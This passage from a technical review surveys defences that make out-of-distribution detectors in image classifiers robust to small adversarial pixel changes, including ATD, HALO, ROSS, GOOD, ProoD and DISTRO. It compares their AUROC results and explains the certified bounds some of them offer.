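Another method, open-set adversarial defence (OSAD), uses no outliers. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, it combines adversarial training on familiar images with three additions meant to make the network rely more on what a picture shows and less on fine pixel patterns. Denoising layers filter the features inside the network. A decoder learns to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one. The network also trains on transformed versions of the images, a form of self-supervision that needs no extra labels. The detector is OpenMax, which uses the logits to estimate the probability that an input belongs to none of the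 known classes.

### The re-test of 2022

These methods' developers had all reported encouraging results, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspected that the tests had been too easy, for reasons that varied by method. ALOE's main tests used an attack budget of only 1/255. The tests of ACET and ATOM did not alter familiar images. OSAD's developers attacked the classifier and then checked whether the detector still worked.

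Whether the attack targets the classifier or the detector makes an especially large difference. In the re-test, OSAD had an AUROC of 82.7% on CIFAR-10 without an attack. An attack on its classifier cut classification accuracy to 41.9% but left the AUROC at 81.3%. An attack on the detector's score, with the same budget, cut the AUROC to 54.4%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained each defence with a budget of 8/255, which they argue is too small to change how a picture looks to a person. They then attacked the complete detector, from pixels to score, with ten steps of PGD at the same budget. Novel images came from eight datasets. They paired most networks with four scores, including MSP, Mahalanobis and OpenMax, so that one poorly chosen score couldn't make a defence look bad.

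Every earlier defence had an AUROC below 50%, the score of a detector that rejects every input, when both familiar and novel images were attacked. On CIFAR-10, ALOE scored 28.7% with MSP and OSAD scored 25.1% with OpenMax. The best of the earlier defences, at 41.5%, was helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a method for training robust classifiers that uses no outliers and was not designed for detection. HAT also had the best result on CIFAR-100, at 36.3%.

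The claim that these defences do worse than guessing needs a qualification, because it holds mainly for attacks on both kinds of image at once. With only one kind attacked, several defences stayed above 50% on CIFAR-10:

- ALOE with MSP had an AUROC of 66.4% under triggering and 53.8% under evasion.
- HAT with OpenMax had 61.3% and 64.8%.
- OSAD with OpenMax had 54.4% and 55.4%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues write in an appendix that attacking one kind at a time is the more reasonable test in practice. That seems right, since a real attacker rarely controls every input. At half the budget, HAT also reached 63.3% with both kinds attacked. These figures are far too low for a safety system, but the defences did reduce the damage. A large undefended vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score fell from 99.5% to 0.0% when both kinds were attacked.

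The re-test also casts doubt on the value of attacking the outliers during training. At 1/255, ALOE had beaten AOE by 13 points. At 8/255, with MSP and both kinds of image attacked, the two were almost equal, at 28.7% and 28.5%.

### Why resisting one attack can weaken resistance to the other

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane to see what each kind of training does. Some points were familiar, and a cluster to their right was novel. They also scattered random points across the plane to stand in for artificial outliers, and set the budget to 1.

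When the network was trained with attacks on only the familiar points, it left a wide margin around them, which protects against triggering. The margin was narrower on the right, where the novel cluster limited it. Training with attacks on only the novel cluster moved the boundary closer to the familiar points on that side, which helped a little against evasion but made triggering easier. With attacks on both, the margin widened only in directions where there was no novel cluster.

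A one-dimensional example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a familiar input sits at 0, a novel one at 3, and the budget is 1. An attacker can move the familiar input up to 1 and the novel one down to 2, so any boundary between 1 and 2 resists both attacks. Training against evasion alone can leave the boundary anywhere below 2, including at 0.5, where a triggering attack can cross it. Training against triggering alone can leave it anywhere above 1, including at 2.5, where an evasion attack can cross it. With a budget of 2, an attacker can move either input to 1.5, so no boundary resists both attacks.

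*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which a perfect solution did exist. The familiar and outlier regions were 4 units apart and an attack could move a point by at most 1.5 units, so attacks from both sides could cover only 3 of the 4 units. Training with attacks on both kinds of point gave full resistance to both attacks, while training with attacks on one kind gave resistance to only one. Photographs are almost always far enough apart at a budget of 8/255 that the same should be possible for them in principle.

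### A discriminator trained on robust features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), separates detection from classification. A classifier trained with HAT turns each image into a list of features $h(x)$. A smaller network, the discriminator $D$, takes these features and outputs a number near 1 for familiar images and near 0 for novel ones.

The discriminator needs examples of novel inputs, and no collection of outliers covers everything. ATD therefore adds a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into artificial features and trains to fool the discriminator. The two networks compete over the objective

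$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \min_{\delta} D(h(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - \max_{\delta} D(h(x'+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

The first term trains the detector against attacks that trigger it, the second against attacks that evade it using real outliers (photographs of food), and the third against generated features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They didn't attack the generated features, because the generator already produces them to fool the discriminator, and attacking them lowered the AUROC in their tests.

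On CIFAR-10, ATD had an AUROC of 94.3% without an attack. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its AUROC was 83.7% under triggering attacks, 86.2% under evasion attacks and 69.3% under both. The evaluation used 100 attack steps against ATD and ten against its rivals, so the comparison didn't favour ATD. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, lowered the AUROC under both attacks only to 68.8%.

Most of this robustness seems to come from the features. ATD's AUROC under both attacks fell to 2.9% when it used features from an ordinary classifier. With robust features but a discriminator trained without attacks, the AUROC was 51.1%, higher than that of any earlier defence in the re-test.

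### Adapting a robust classifier to detection

HALO (helper-based adversarial OOD detection) again uses a single network. It adapts TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers. A classifier's errors under attack consist of images it misclassifies even without an attack and images it classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. TRADES has a separate loss term for each, so the developer can choose how much accuracy on unattacked images to give up for robustness.

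Lyons Keenan and colleagues applied the same split to detection. They measure how much an attack changes the network's output $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, which is zero if the two outputs are identical. The losses for a familiar image and an outlier are

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\delta} \text{KL}\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma \log p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)$$

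$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \text{KL}\big(p(x'), \mathcal{U}\big) + \beta \max_{\delta} \text{KL}\big(p(x'), p(x'+\delta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution. Training minimises the average of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ plus $\eta$ times the average of $\ell_{\text{out}}$. The terms with $\beta$ look the same but train against different attacks. The output for a clean stop sign is sharply peaked, so the attack tends to move it away from that peak, much as triggering does. The output for an outlier is nearly uniform, so the attack has to make it peaked, as evasion does.

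The term with $\gamma$ comes from HAT. Adversarial training tends to push decision boundaries further from the training images than the budget requires, which lowers accuracy. The helper image $\tilde x = x + 2\delta$ is twice as far from $x$ as the attacked image $x + \delta$, and its label $\tilde y$ is the class an ordinary classifier predicts for $x + \delta$. If the attack makes the ordinary classifier label a stop sign "yield", HALO trains its own network to predict "yield" for the helper image. This helps keep the network's "stop" region from extending much beyond the budget.

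When HALO's parts were tested separately, the outliers mattered most. With both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images attacked, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 46.3% for TRADES alone, 58.8% for HALO without the helper term and 60.4% for the full method. Adding a matching helper term for outliers lowered the average to 51.1%.

The developer can also weight the two attacks differently by giving each loss its own $\beta$, but this had little effect. Under triggering attacks, the settings that Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose as best against triggering had an average AUROC of 78.0%, and those they chose as best against evasion had 77.6%. Under evasion attacks, the figures were 80.4% and 80.7%, respectively.

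### How the methods compare

Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained most of these methods with the same set-up and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table shows each method's AUROC averaged over six novel datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The figures for ACET come from the ATOM experiments, which used a different network and a partly different set of novel images.

| Method | Trained against | Training budget | Clean AUROC | Triggering | Evasion | Both | Classifier accuracy lost |
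|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | Evasion | 8/255 | 97.7% | – | 78.1% | – | 2.9 points |
| ATOM | Evasion | 8/255 | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% | none |
| ALOE | Both | 8/255 | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% | 0.2 points at 1/255 |
| OSAD | Attacks on the classifier | 8/255 | 79.1% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% | – |
| ATD | Both | 8/255 | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% | about 11 points |
| HALO | Both | 8/255 | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% | about 10 points |

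The accuracy losses for ATD and HALO are rough estimates, because they come from comparing HAT's 83.6% and HALO's 84.2% with the 94.4% of an ordinary network of another type in the ATOM experiments. They are still large enough to matter. Even without an attack, the HALO classifier misclassifies about 1,600 of 10,000 familiar images, compared with about 600 for the ordinary network. ATOM never alters familiar images, so it avoids this loss but has no protection against triggering.

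Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that HALO improved on the next best method by an average of 3.15 points on clean images, 8.99 under triggering, 6.79 under evasion and 5.44 under both. The next best method is the strongest rival on each dataset, so it differs from one dataset to another. Compared with ATD alone, the average gains are 3.1, 11.7, 7.3 and 12.9 points, in the same order.

The handwritten-digit dataset strongly affects these averages. ATD beat HALO on it by 95.5% to 77.1% under both attacks, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting to a simple dataset. Without the digits, ATD averages 39.6% under both attacks, below the 48.6% of plain TRADES, which uses no outliers, while HALO averages 58.8%. HALO did worst on CIFAR-100, the novel images most similar to CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 48.9% under both attacks.

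ATD's score of 48.9% in this comparison is also well below the 69.3% that its developers reported, partly because they used a feature network trained on about 500,000 additional web images labeled by an ordinary classifier. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave both methods this extra data and a longer training run, ATD rose to 59.1%, only slightly behind HALO's 60.8%. A developer with plenty of additional familiar images therefore has less reason to prefer HALO.

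The attack on HALO was probably almost as strong as PGD can make it, since increasing the steps from 40 to 120 lowered the AUROC under both attacks by less than 0.1 points. But the attack pushed the network's output towards or away from the uniform distribution, while the detector used a related score, GEN. Attacking GEN directly might lower the AUROC slightly more.

HALO did far better on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. With textures as the novel images, its AUROC was 99.8% without an attack, 98.3% under either attack alone and 94.3% under both. Under both attacks, ATD reached 81.0% and a network trained with plain outlier exposure reached 0.4%. These results and ALOE's suggest that robust detection is much easier when the familiar images follow a fixed design. Textures also look very unlike traffic signs, so a mailbox or an advertising board shaped like a sign would be a harder test.

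### Smoothing the loss

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (SaGD) avoids large outlier collections. A known problem in adversarial training is that the loss can rise steeply when the weights change only slightly. Training then converges badly, and the features are less useful for telling familiar images from novel ones. To counter this, SaGD uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights where the loss stays low when they change slightly.

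The features lie on two curved surfaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. On the sphere, one loss pulls each image towards the centre of its class and another pushes the class centres apart, so that novel images are more likely to fall far from every centre. The hyperbolic space suits data with a hierarchy, such as animals, dogs and dog breeds.

For training, SaGD uses an attack called Jitter instead of PGD's usual objective. Before the softmax, Jitter divides the logits by their largest absolute value and multiplies them by 10. Logits of 100, 70 and 60 become 10, 7 and 6, which keeps the output far enough from certainty that the gradient doesn't vanish. The attack then moves the output away from the correct label. Like OSAD, SaGD therefore trains on attacks against the classifier, so resistance to attacks on the detector has to come indirectly from that training.

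Compared with ATD, SaGD lowered the FPR95 by 14.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.7 on CIFAR-100, and raised the AUROC by 7.5 and 10.2 points. These gains are averages over six conditions (five different attacks and no attack), so they can't be compared with the columns in the table. They suggest that a detector can match or beat ATD without a large set of outliers.

### Outliers, image size and the fixed budget

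For methods that use outliers, the choice of collection can matter as much as the method. In the ATOM experiments, Chen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with ImageNet crops as outliers instead of small web images. The share of attacked novel images that ACET accepted fell from 74.5% to 17.1%, a larger drop than switching from ACET to ATOM had produced with the web images. ATOM's own share fell from 20.6% to 7.5%. A developer can't know in advance which collection will resemble the novel inputs that an attacker starts from, so published results may not carry over to a new application. One response is to add more varied outliers, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite RODEO, a 2024 method that does this using models trained on images and text.

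Results are much worse on more varied familiar data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, HALO's average AUROC was 77.2% without an attack, 52.0% under triggering, 52.0% under evasion and 30.1% under both combined. TRADES scored almost exactly the same under the combined attacks, and no method in that comparison exceeded 50% under them on any dataset. The number of classes explains only part of the drop. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues kept 25 of the 100 classes and used CIFAR-10 as the novel images, HALO's AUROC under triggering rose from 42.5% to 50.9%.

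They also tested on TinyImageNet, but shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and cut the budget to 2/255. HALO's AUROC under both attacks ranged from 33.4% to 44.2%, and OSAD beat it on four of the five novel datasets. ATD averaged 29.5%, whereas its developers had reported 63.5% on TinyImageNet at twice that budget, with different novel images and their own training set-up. Because two tests of the same method differed this much, it is hard to predict how any of these detectors would perform on full-size photographs.

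All of these methods also fix the budget before training starts. An attacker can exceed it, and a network trained for changes of up to eight brightness levels won't necessarily resist changes of twelve. HALO's helper term even trains the classifier to change its answer at twice the distance of the training attack, because resistance beyond the budget reduces accuracy. A developer who underestimates the attacker may therefore lose more protection with HALO than with a method that leaves wider margins.

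## Noise averaging and certified bounds

A detector that resists every attack tried so far may still fail against a better one. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, re-tested the published ATOM detector with attacks that started from several versions of each novel image. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, less than a third of the one used to train ATOM, the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.4% when the novel images came from CIFAR-100 and to 8.6% when they were house numbers.

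A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a given perturbation budget can move its score past a stated bound. Researchers have derived such proofs mainly through smoothing, which scores many noisy copies of an input and combines the results, and interval bounds, which track how far each value inside the network can move. Smoothing can also be used as a practical defence without a proof.

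### ROSS: the median of 25 noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS as an addition to existing scores such as energy or fDBD. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add normally distributed noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels.
2. Score each copy with the existing detector.
3. Take the median $m$ of the scores.
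4. Take the median absolute deviation $s$, the median distance of the scores from $m$.
5. If $m$ is above $m_{95}$, the value that 95% of held-out familiar inputs exceed, add a bonus that grows as $s$ shrinks.

The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m \le m_{95} \\ m_{95} + (m - m_{95})\left(1 + \dfrac{\lambda}{s}\right) & \text{if } m > m_{95} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. Suppose five noisy copies of a stop sign score 9.6, 9.9, 10, 10.2 and 13. The median is 10, and the distances from it are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 3, so $s$ is 0.2. The stray 13 affects neither figure. If $m_{95}$ is 8, the final score is 8 + 2 × 1.25, or 10.5. A mailbox with the same median but less stable scores, with $s = 1$, gets 10.1. Another mailbox with a median of 6 gets no bonus, however stable its scores are.

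The bonus never moves a score across $m_{95}$, so a detector with its threshold at $m_{95}$ accepts the same inputs with or without it. Stoica and colleagues report that the bonus lowered the average FPR95 of the GEN score on unattacked images from 53.8% to 45.8%. This drop is possible only because FPR95 uses a threshold recomputed on the test images, and that threshold must have been above $m_{95}$. With fDBD, the bonus made almost no difference (40.1% without it and 40.3% with it). Most of the protection must therefore come from the median.

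That protection is limited. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best variant, ROSS with fDBD, had an AUROC of 59.1% under triggering and 58.8% under evasion, compared with 35.5% and 17.9% for fDBD alone. Its FPR95 was still above 80% under both attacks. On CIFAR-100, every variant had an AUROC below 50% at this budget. HALO reached an AUROC of almost 80% on CIFAR-10 under either attack, but its developers had to retrain the network and used partly different novel images.

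More noise makes the score harder to attack, but it also hides what the picture shows. These are the AUROCs of ROSS with the GEN score on CIFAR-10:

| Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | Triggering, 8/255 | Evasion, 8/255 | FPR95, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% | 32.2% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% | 36.1% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% | 82.1% |

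At $\sigma = 0.1$, the detector's AUROC on unattacked images is 6.4 points lower than at the lowest noise level, a loss that Stoica and colleagues call minimal. At the usual threshold, it accepts 46% of unaltered novel images. At $\sigma = 0.25$, attacks do little further damage because the detector hardly works even on unattacked images.

Computing time is a smaller problem. A graphics processor can score the 25 copies together, so the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. Using five copies instead of 25 changed the AUROC under attack by less than one point.

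### The adaptive test of ROSS

The attacks in these experiments followed the gradient of the underlying score at the original image. ROSS evaluates that score at 25 noisy copies, each typically about 5.5 away from the image in Euclidean distance, while the attack can move the image by at most 1.74. A pattern tuned to the exact image may lose much of its effect on those copies. An attacker who knew about ROSS would look for a pattern that works on noisy copies, usually by averaging the gradient over many random draws of noise, a method called expectation over transformation.

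Stoica and colleagues tried such an attack on a five-copy version of ROSS at 4/255. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher and the FPR95 about 7 points lower. They cite earlier work in which averaging gradients helped only when the noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.5.

This is weak evidence of security. An adaptive attacker can start from the result of the standard attack and keep whichever pattern works better, so the best adaptive attack can't be weaker than the standard one. If theirs was weaker, their search missed stronger patterns. They also give no table and don't state which underlying score they used or whether the attack was evasion or triggering. The test didn't cover 8/255 or the recommended 25 copies. They report, again without figures, that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade ROSS within 8/255. The 59% is therefore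 best read as an upper limit on ROSS's performance at that budget.

### A certificate for the median

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives a certificate for the median of noisy scores, developed for systems that locate objects in photographs. Earlier smoothing certificates used the mean and depend on the highest and lowest values the score could take, so they are useless for an unbounded score such as energy. Extreme values barely affect the median, so its certificate does not depend on those limits.

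Suppose an attacker changes the image $x$ by a pattern $\delta$ of Euclidean length $d$. Let $P_x(t)$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ that score at most $t$, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then, for any score whatsoever,

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(P_{x+\delta}(t)\big) \ge \Phi^{-1}\big(P_x(t)\big) - \frac{d}{\sigma}$$

The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with scores up to $t$ on one side and higher scores on the other. If $x$ is a distance $a$ from the boundary on the low-scoring side, the share of noisy copies that score at most $t$ is $\Phi(a/\sigma)$. Moving $x$ a distance $d$ towards the boundary lowers this share to $\Phi((a-d)/\sigma)$. No other arrangement of scores with the same starting share gives a larger drop for a change of the same size.

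Now choose $t$ so that a share $\Phi(d/\sigma)$ of the copies of the original image score at most $t$. The right-hand side becomes zero, so at least half of the copies of the altered image also score at most $t$, and their median can't exceed it. The same argument works from below. If $Q_x(p)$ is the score that a share $p$ of the original's copies do not exceed, then

$$Q_x\big(\Phi(-d/\sigma)\big) \le m(x+\delta) \le Q_x\big(\Phi(d/\sigma)\big)$$

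If an input is changed by as much as the noise's standard deviation, the median score of its noisy copies stays between the 16% and 84% quantiles of the original scores. This certificate covers both attacks. No change of that length can get a mailbox accepted if 84% of its noisy copies score below the threshold, or get a stop sign rejected if 84% of its copies score above it. The certificate also covers ROSS with a threshold of $m_{95}$, because the bonus doesn't affect decisions there. However, a median of only 25 copies is an estimate.

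The trouble is the length of the changes in question. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has length

$$d = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, this change is about 17 standard deviations long. The bound then refers to scores that fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{67}$ would exceed, so it provides no information. At 1/255, the change is about 2.2 standard deviations long, and the median stays between the 1.5% and 98.5% quantiles.

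Even this smaller bound requires more than 25 copies. The highest of 25 scores reaches the 98.5% quantile only about 31% of the time, and a developer would need around 460 copies to reach it with 99.9% confidence. At 2/255, the corresponding number is about a million copies. Getting the same quantiles at 8/255 as at 1/255 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, but ROSS already performs close to chance when the standard deviation is 0.25.

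Chiang and colleagues had similar difficulties with a smaller change. They used 2,000 noisy copies of each photograph, with $\sigma = 0.25$, and allowed changes of length up to 0.36, which would be 1.7 brightness levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image and much less on a large photograph. Without an attack, smoothing lowered the detector's average precision from 48.7% to about 32%, and the certified precision was about 4%. An actual attack reduced the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%. Either the certificate is far from tight or the attack was weak, and Chiang and colleagues favour the first explanation.

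### Carrying intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation limits each pixel separately, so it suits per-pixel budgets better. It starts with an interval for every pixel value, from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and computes an interval for every unit in the next layer. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the bounds are

$$\overline{z}' = \max\big(0,\; W^{+}\overline{z} + W^{-}\underline{z} + b\big), \qquad \underline{z}' = \max\big(0,\; W^{+}\underline{z} + W^{-}\overline{z} + b\big)$$

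where $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. For example, take a unit that doubles one pixel value and subtracts another. If the values are 0.50 and 0.30 and the budget is 0.01, its output is at most 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and at least 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67.

These bounds always hold, but they can be loose because the method treats the units in a layer as independent. If two units both compute this sum and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true difference is always zero, but the computed interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so the network has to be fairly shallow and trained to keep the intervals narrow.

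Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used the method to cap a classifier's confidence around novel inputs. Their training method, GOOD, first finds an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$ anywhere within the budget. The confidence can then be at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

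If "stop" can lead "yield" by at most 0.5 and "speed limit" by at most 0.7, the share for "stop" can't exceed $1/(1 + e^{-0.5} + e^{-0.7})$, or 48%. If the caps for the other classes are lower, a detector with a threshold of 0.90 will reject this mailbox after any change within the budget. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network provably stayed below 22.7% confidence for every change of up to 0.01 to a picture of a chimpanzee.

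GOOD trains the network to reduce these bounds on outliers. Doing this for all outliers worked badly on CIFAR-10 because the outlier collection contained pictures of the same ten classes, and the network could reduce the bounds on those only by becoming less confident on familiar images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained versions that reduce the bounds only for the easiest outliers in each batch, such as the first 80%, and reduce confidence only on the unaltered versions of the rest.

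The guaranteed AUROC is the chance that an unaltered familiar image scores above the proven upper limit on the score of a random novel one. No evasion attack within the budget can push the AUROC below this figure. With house numbers as the familiar data and a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, the guaranteed AUROC was 97.3% against CIFAR-100, 98.1% against CIFAR-10 and 98.9% against pictures of classrooms. The classifier's accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% after ordinary training. When familiar images are this uniform, a developer can get near-perfect certified protection against evasion with little or no loss of accuracy.

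Guarantees were much weaker on other data. With handwritten digits as the familiar data and a budget of 0.3, the network separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0% before an attack, but the guaranteed AUROC under attack was only 3.3%. The strongest attack lowered the AUROC to 53.8%, so the true worst case lies between 3.3% and 53.8%.

### Separating the proof from the classifier

GOOD's need for a shallow network limits its accuracy to about 90% on CIFAR-10, and Meinke and colleagues could not get it above 25% on CIFAR-100. Their own method, ProoD, leaves classification to an ordinary network. A small second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the input is familiar, and the system combines the two:

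$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, p_{\text{class}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

Even if an attacker pushes the classifier's own confidence to 1, the combined confidence can't exceed $\frac{K-1}{K}\,\overline{q} + \frac{1}{K}$, where $\overline{q}$ is the interval bound on the discriminator. With three classes and $\overline{q} = 0.4$, the cap is 60%. Adding a discriminator to a finished classifier never changes which class ranks highest, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

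ProoD also removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are ReLU outputs, which can't be negative. As an image moves outwards along a ray, these outputs can't keep falling, so if at least one keeps growing, $q$ tends to zero and the confidence tends to $1/K$.

Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD for comparison. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. "GOOD, 80%" is the version that enforces the bound on the easiest 80% of outliers. An ordinary classifier was 95.0% accurate.

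| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: clean | attacked | guaranteed | House numbers: clean | attacked | guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, 80% | 87.4% | 76.7% | 57.1% | 47.1% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 87.0% | 67.8% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 62.6% | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 62.9% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |

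ProoD's bounds are tight, with attacked and guaranteed figures less than one point apart. At the larger budget of 8/255, where the median certificate gave no information, ProoD still guaranteed 39.2% and 46.9% on the two datasets. On full-size photographs of animals, with a budget of 0.01, it guaranteed 57.5% against flowers, 67.4% against aircraft and 65.7% against cars, and its accuracy was 97.3%. On CIFAR-100 its guarantees were much lower, at 17% to 23% on the three sets of novel photographs in the main test.

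A guaranteed AUROC above 50% is still not much use to someone who has to choose a threshold. ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 was between 99.9% and 100% on all the main datasets. Actual attacks got at least 98.7% of the novel images accepted, so loose bounds do not explain this result. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure, and ProoD is an example of this at the usual threshold.

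The discriminator alone does better under attack than the full system. On the animal photographs, it provably accepts at most 65.2% of altered flowers, but it also accepts 59.2% of unaltered ones, compared with 18.5% for the full system. A developer could combine the two by accepting an input only if both accept it. This would limit acceptance to 65.2% for altered flowers and 18.5% for unaltered ones. However, the combined system might reject up to 10% of familiar images instead of 5%, which could double reviewers' routine workload.

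### Removing the noise before classification

Smoothing lowers accuracy because most networks perform poorly on noisy images. Diffusion-denoised smoothing adds the noise, removes most of it with a diffusion model trained to clean images, and passes the result to an unchanged classifier. *Beyond Classification* (2025) examines how this procedure affects tasks other than classification. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) applies the procedure to OOD detection. Its method, DISTRO, places a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator.

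On CIFAR-10, DISTRO's accuracy was 95.5%, the same as ProoD's. Under evasion attacks with a budget of 0.01, its average AUROC was 83.2%, compared with 64.2% for ProoD. When Franco and colleagues retrained both on the same type of network, the gap narrowed, with DISTRO at 71.7% and ProoD at 64.6%. Both of DISTRO's AUROC figures under attack may be too high, because the denoiser's randomness makes gradients less reliable and standard attacks less effective. The guaranteed AUROC from interval bounds stayed at about 59.5%, since that proof depends on the discriminator, not the denoiser.

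Franco and colleagues also report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for changes measured by Euclidean length, but this figure does not limit the damage an attack can do. Their theorem starts from the smoothed confidence $p$, the average confidence over noisy copies in the leading class. If $p > 1/2$, then for any change shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ the confidence stays below

$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

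For $p = 0.6$ the cap is 0.80. Above about $p = 0.66$ the cap exceeds 1 and has no effect, because confidence can't exceed 1. At the paper's noise level of 0.12, the cap is below 1 only for changes shorter than about 0.05, or a quarter of a brightness level per value.

The AUROC calculation based on these caps is a bigger problem. It replaces the scores of both familiar and novel images with the caps. Because the caps rise with $p$, the ranking is the same as that of the unattacked smoothed confidences. The calculation also gives a score of zero to every image with $p \le 1/2$, so a novel image with low confidence counts as safely rejected although no proof covers it. By this measure the ATOM detector scored 97.2%, but an actual attack with a per-pixel budget of 0.01 cut its AUROC to 44.7%.

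A better bound for Gaussian smoothing exists, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates it in closed form:

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\Big) \;\le\; p(x+\delta) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{d}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The bound never exceeds 1, works for any $p$ and limits how far the smoothed confidence can rise or fall. If the change to an image has a length equal to the noise's standard deviation, a familiar image with a smoothed confidence of 0.90 keeps at least 0.61, and a novel one at 0.40 rises to at most 0.77. At DISTRO's noise level, a change of this length spread evenly over the image alters each value by only about half a brightness level.

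### Certificates against triggering

GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO certify only against evasion. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out triggering, arguing that some small changes make a familiar image so atypical that a detector should arguably reject it, and that robustness on familiar images reduces accuracy. ProoD's design also rules out a useful certificate against triggering. Its confidence depends on an ordinary classifier whose own confidence has no proven lower bound, so an attacker might lower ProoD's confidence to $1/K$ even if the discriminator still gave a probability of 1 that the image was familiar.

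Pairing ProoD's discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier could reduce the damage from triggering, but would not guarantee a limit on it. Meinke and colleagues tested this combination with an 87.4% accurate classifier and measured only evasion. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC under attack was 75.6%, much higher than with the ordinary classifier, but the guaranteed AUROC fell from 46.1% to 14.3%. The two-sided smoothing bounds cover triggering, but on CIFAR-10 they are informative only for changes of about one brightness level or less.

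Newer certificates address other kinds of attack. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) applies smoothing to time-series anomaly detectors and measures changes to the input by dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for shifts in timing. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) covers detectors that keep learning from the inputs they accept. An attacker can corrupt such a detector by getting novel inputs into its reference set. The paper's detector, WARDEN, has certified limits on how many novel inputs get in and how many familiar inputs it wrongly rejects as a result.

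In a stress test, the attacker moved the features of each novel input part of the way towards those of the nearest trusted familiar input. Both certified limits held at every strength of attack, and WARDEN rejected an average of 4.5% to 5.8% of familiar inputs. But the share of novel inputs it caught fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the attacker moved their features a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters of the way. The certificate protects the reference set and the fallback's workload from injected inputs but puts no limit on evasion. It also assumes that the attacker can't alter familiar inputs, so it doesn't cover direct triggering.

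## Attacks with limited access and incidents in deployed systems

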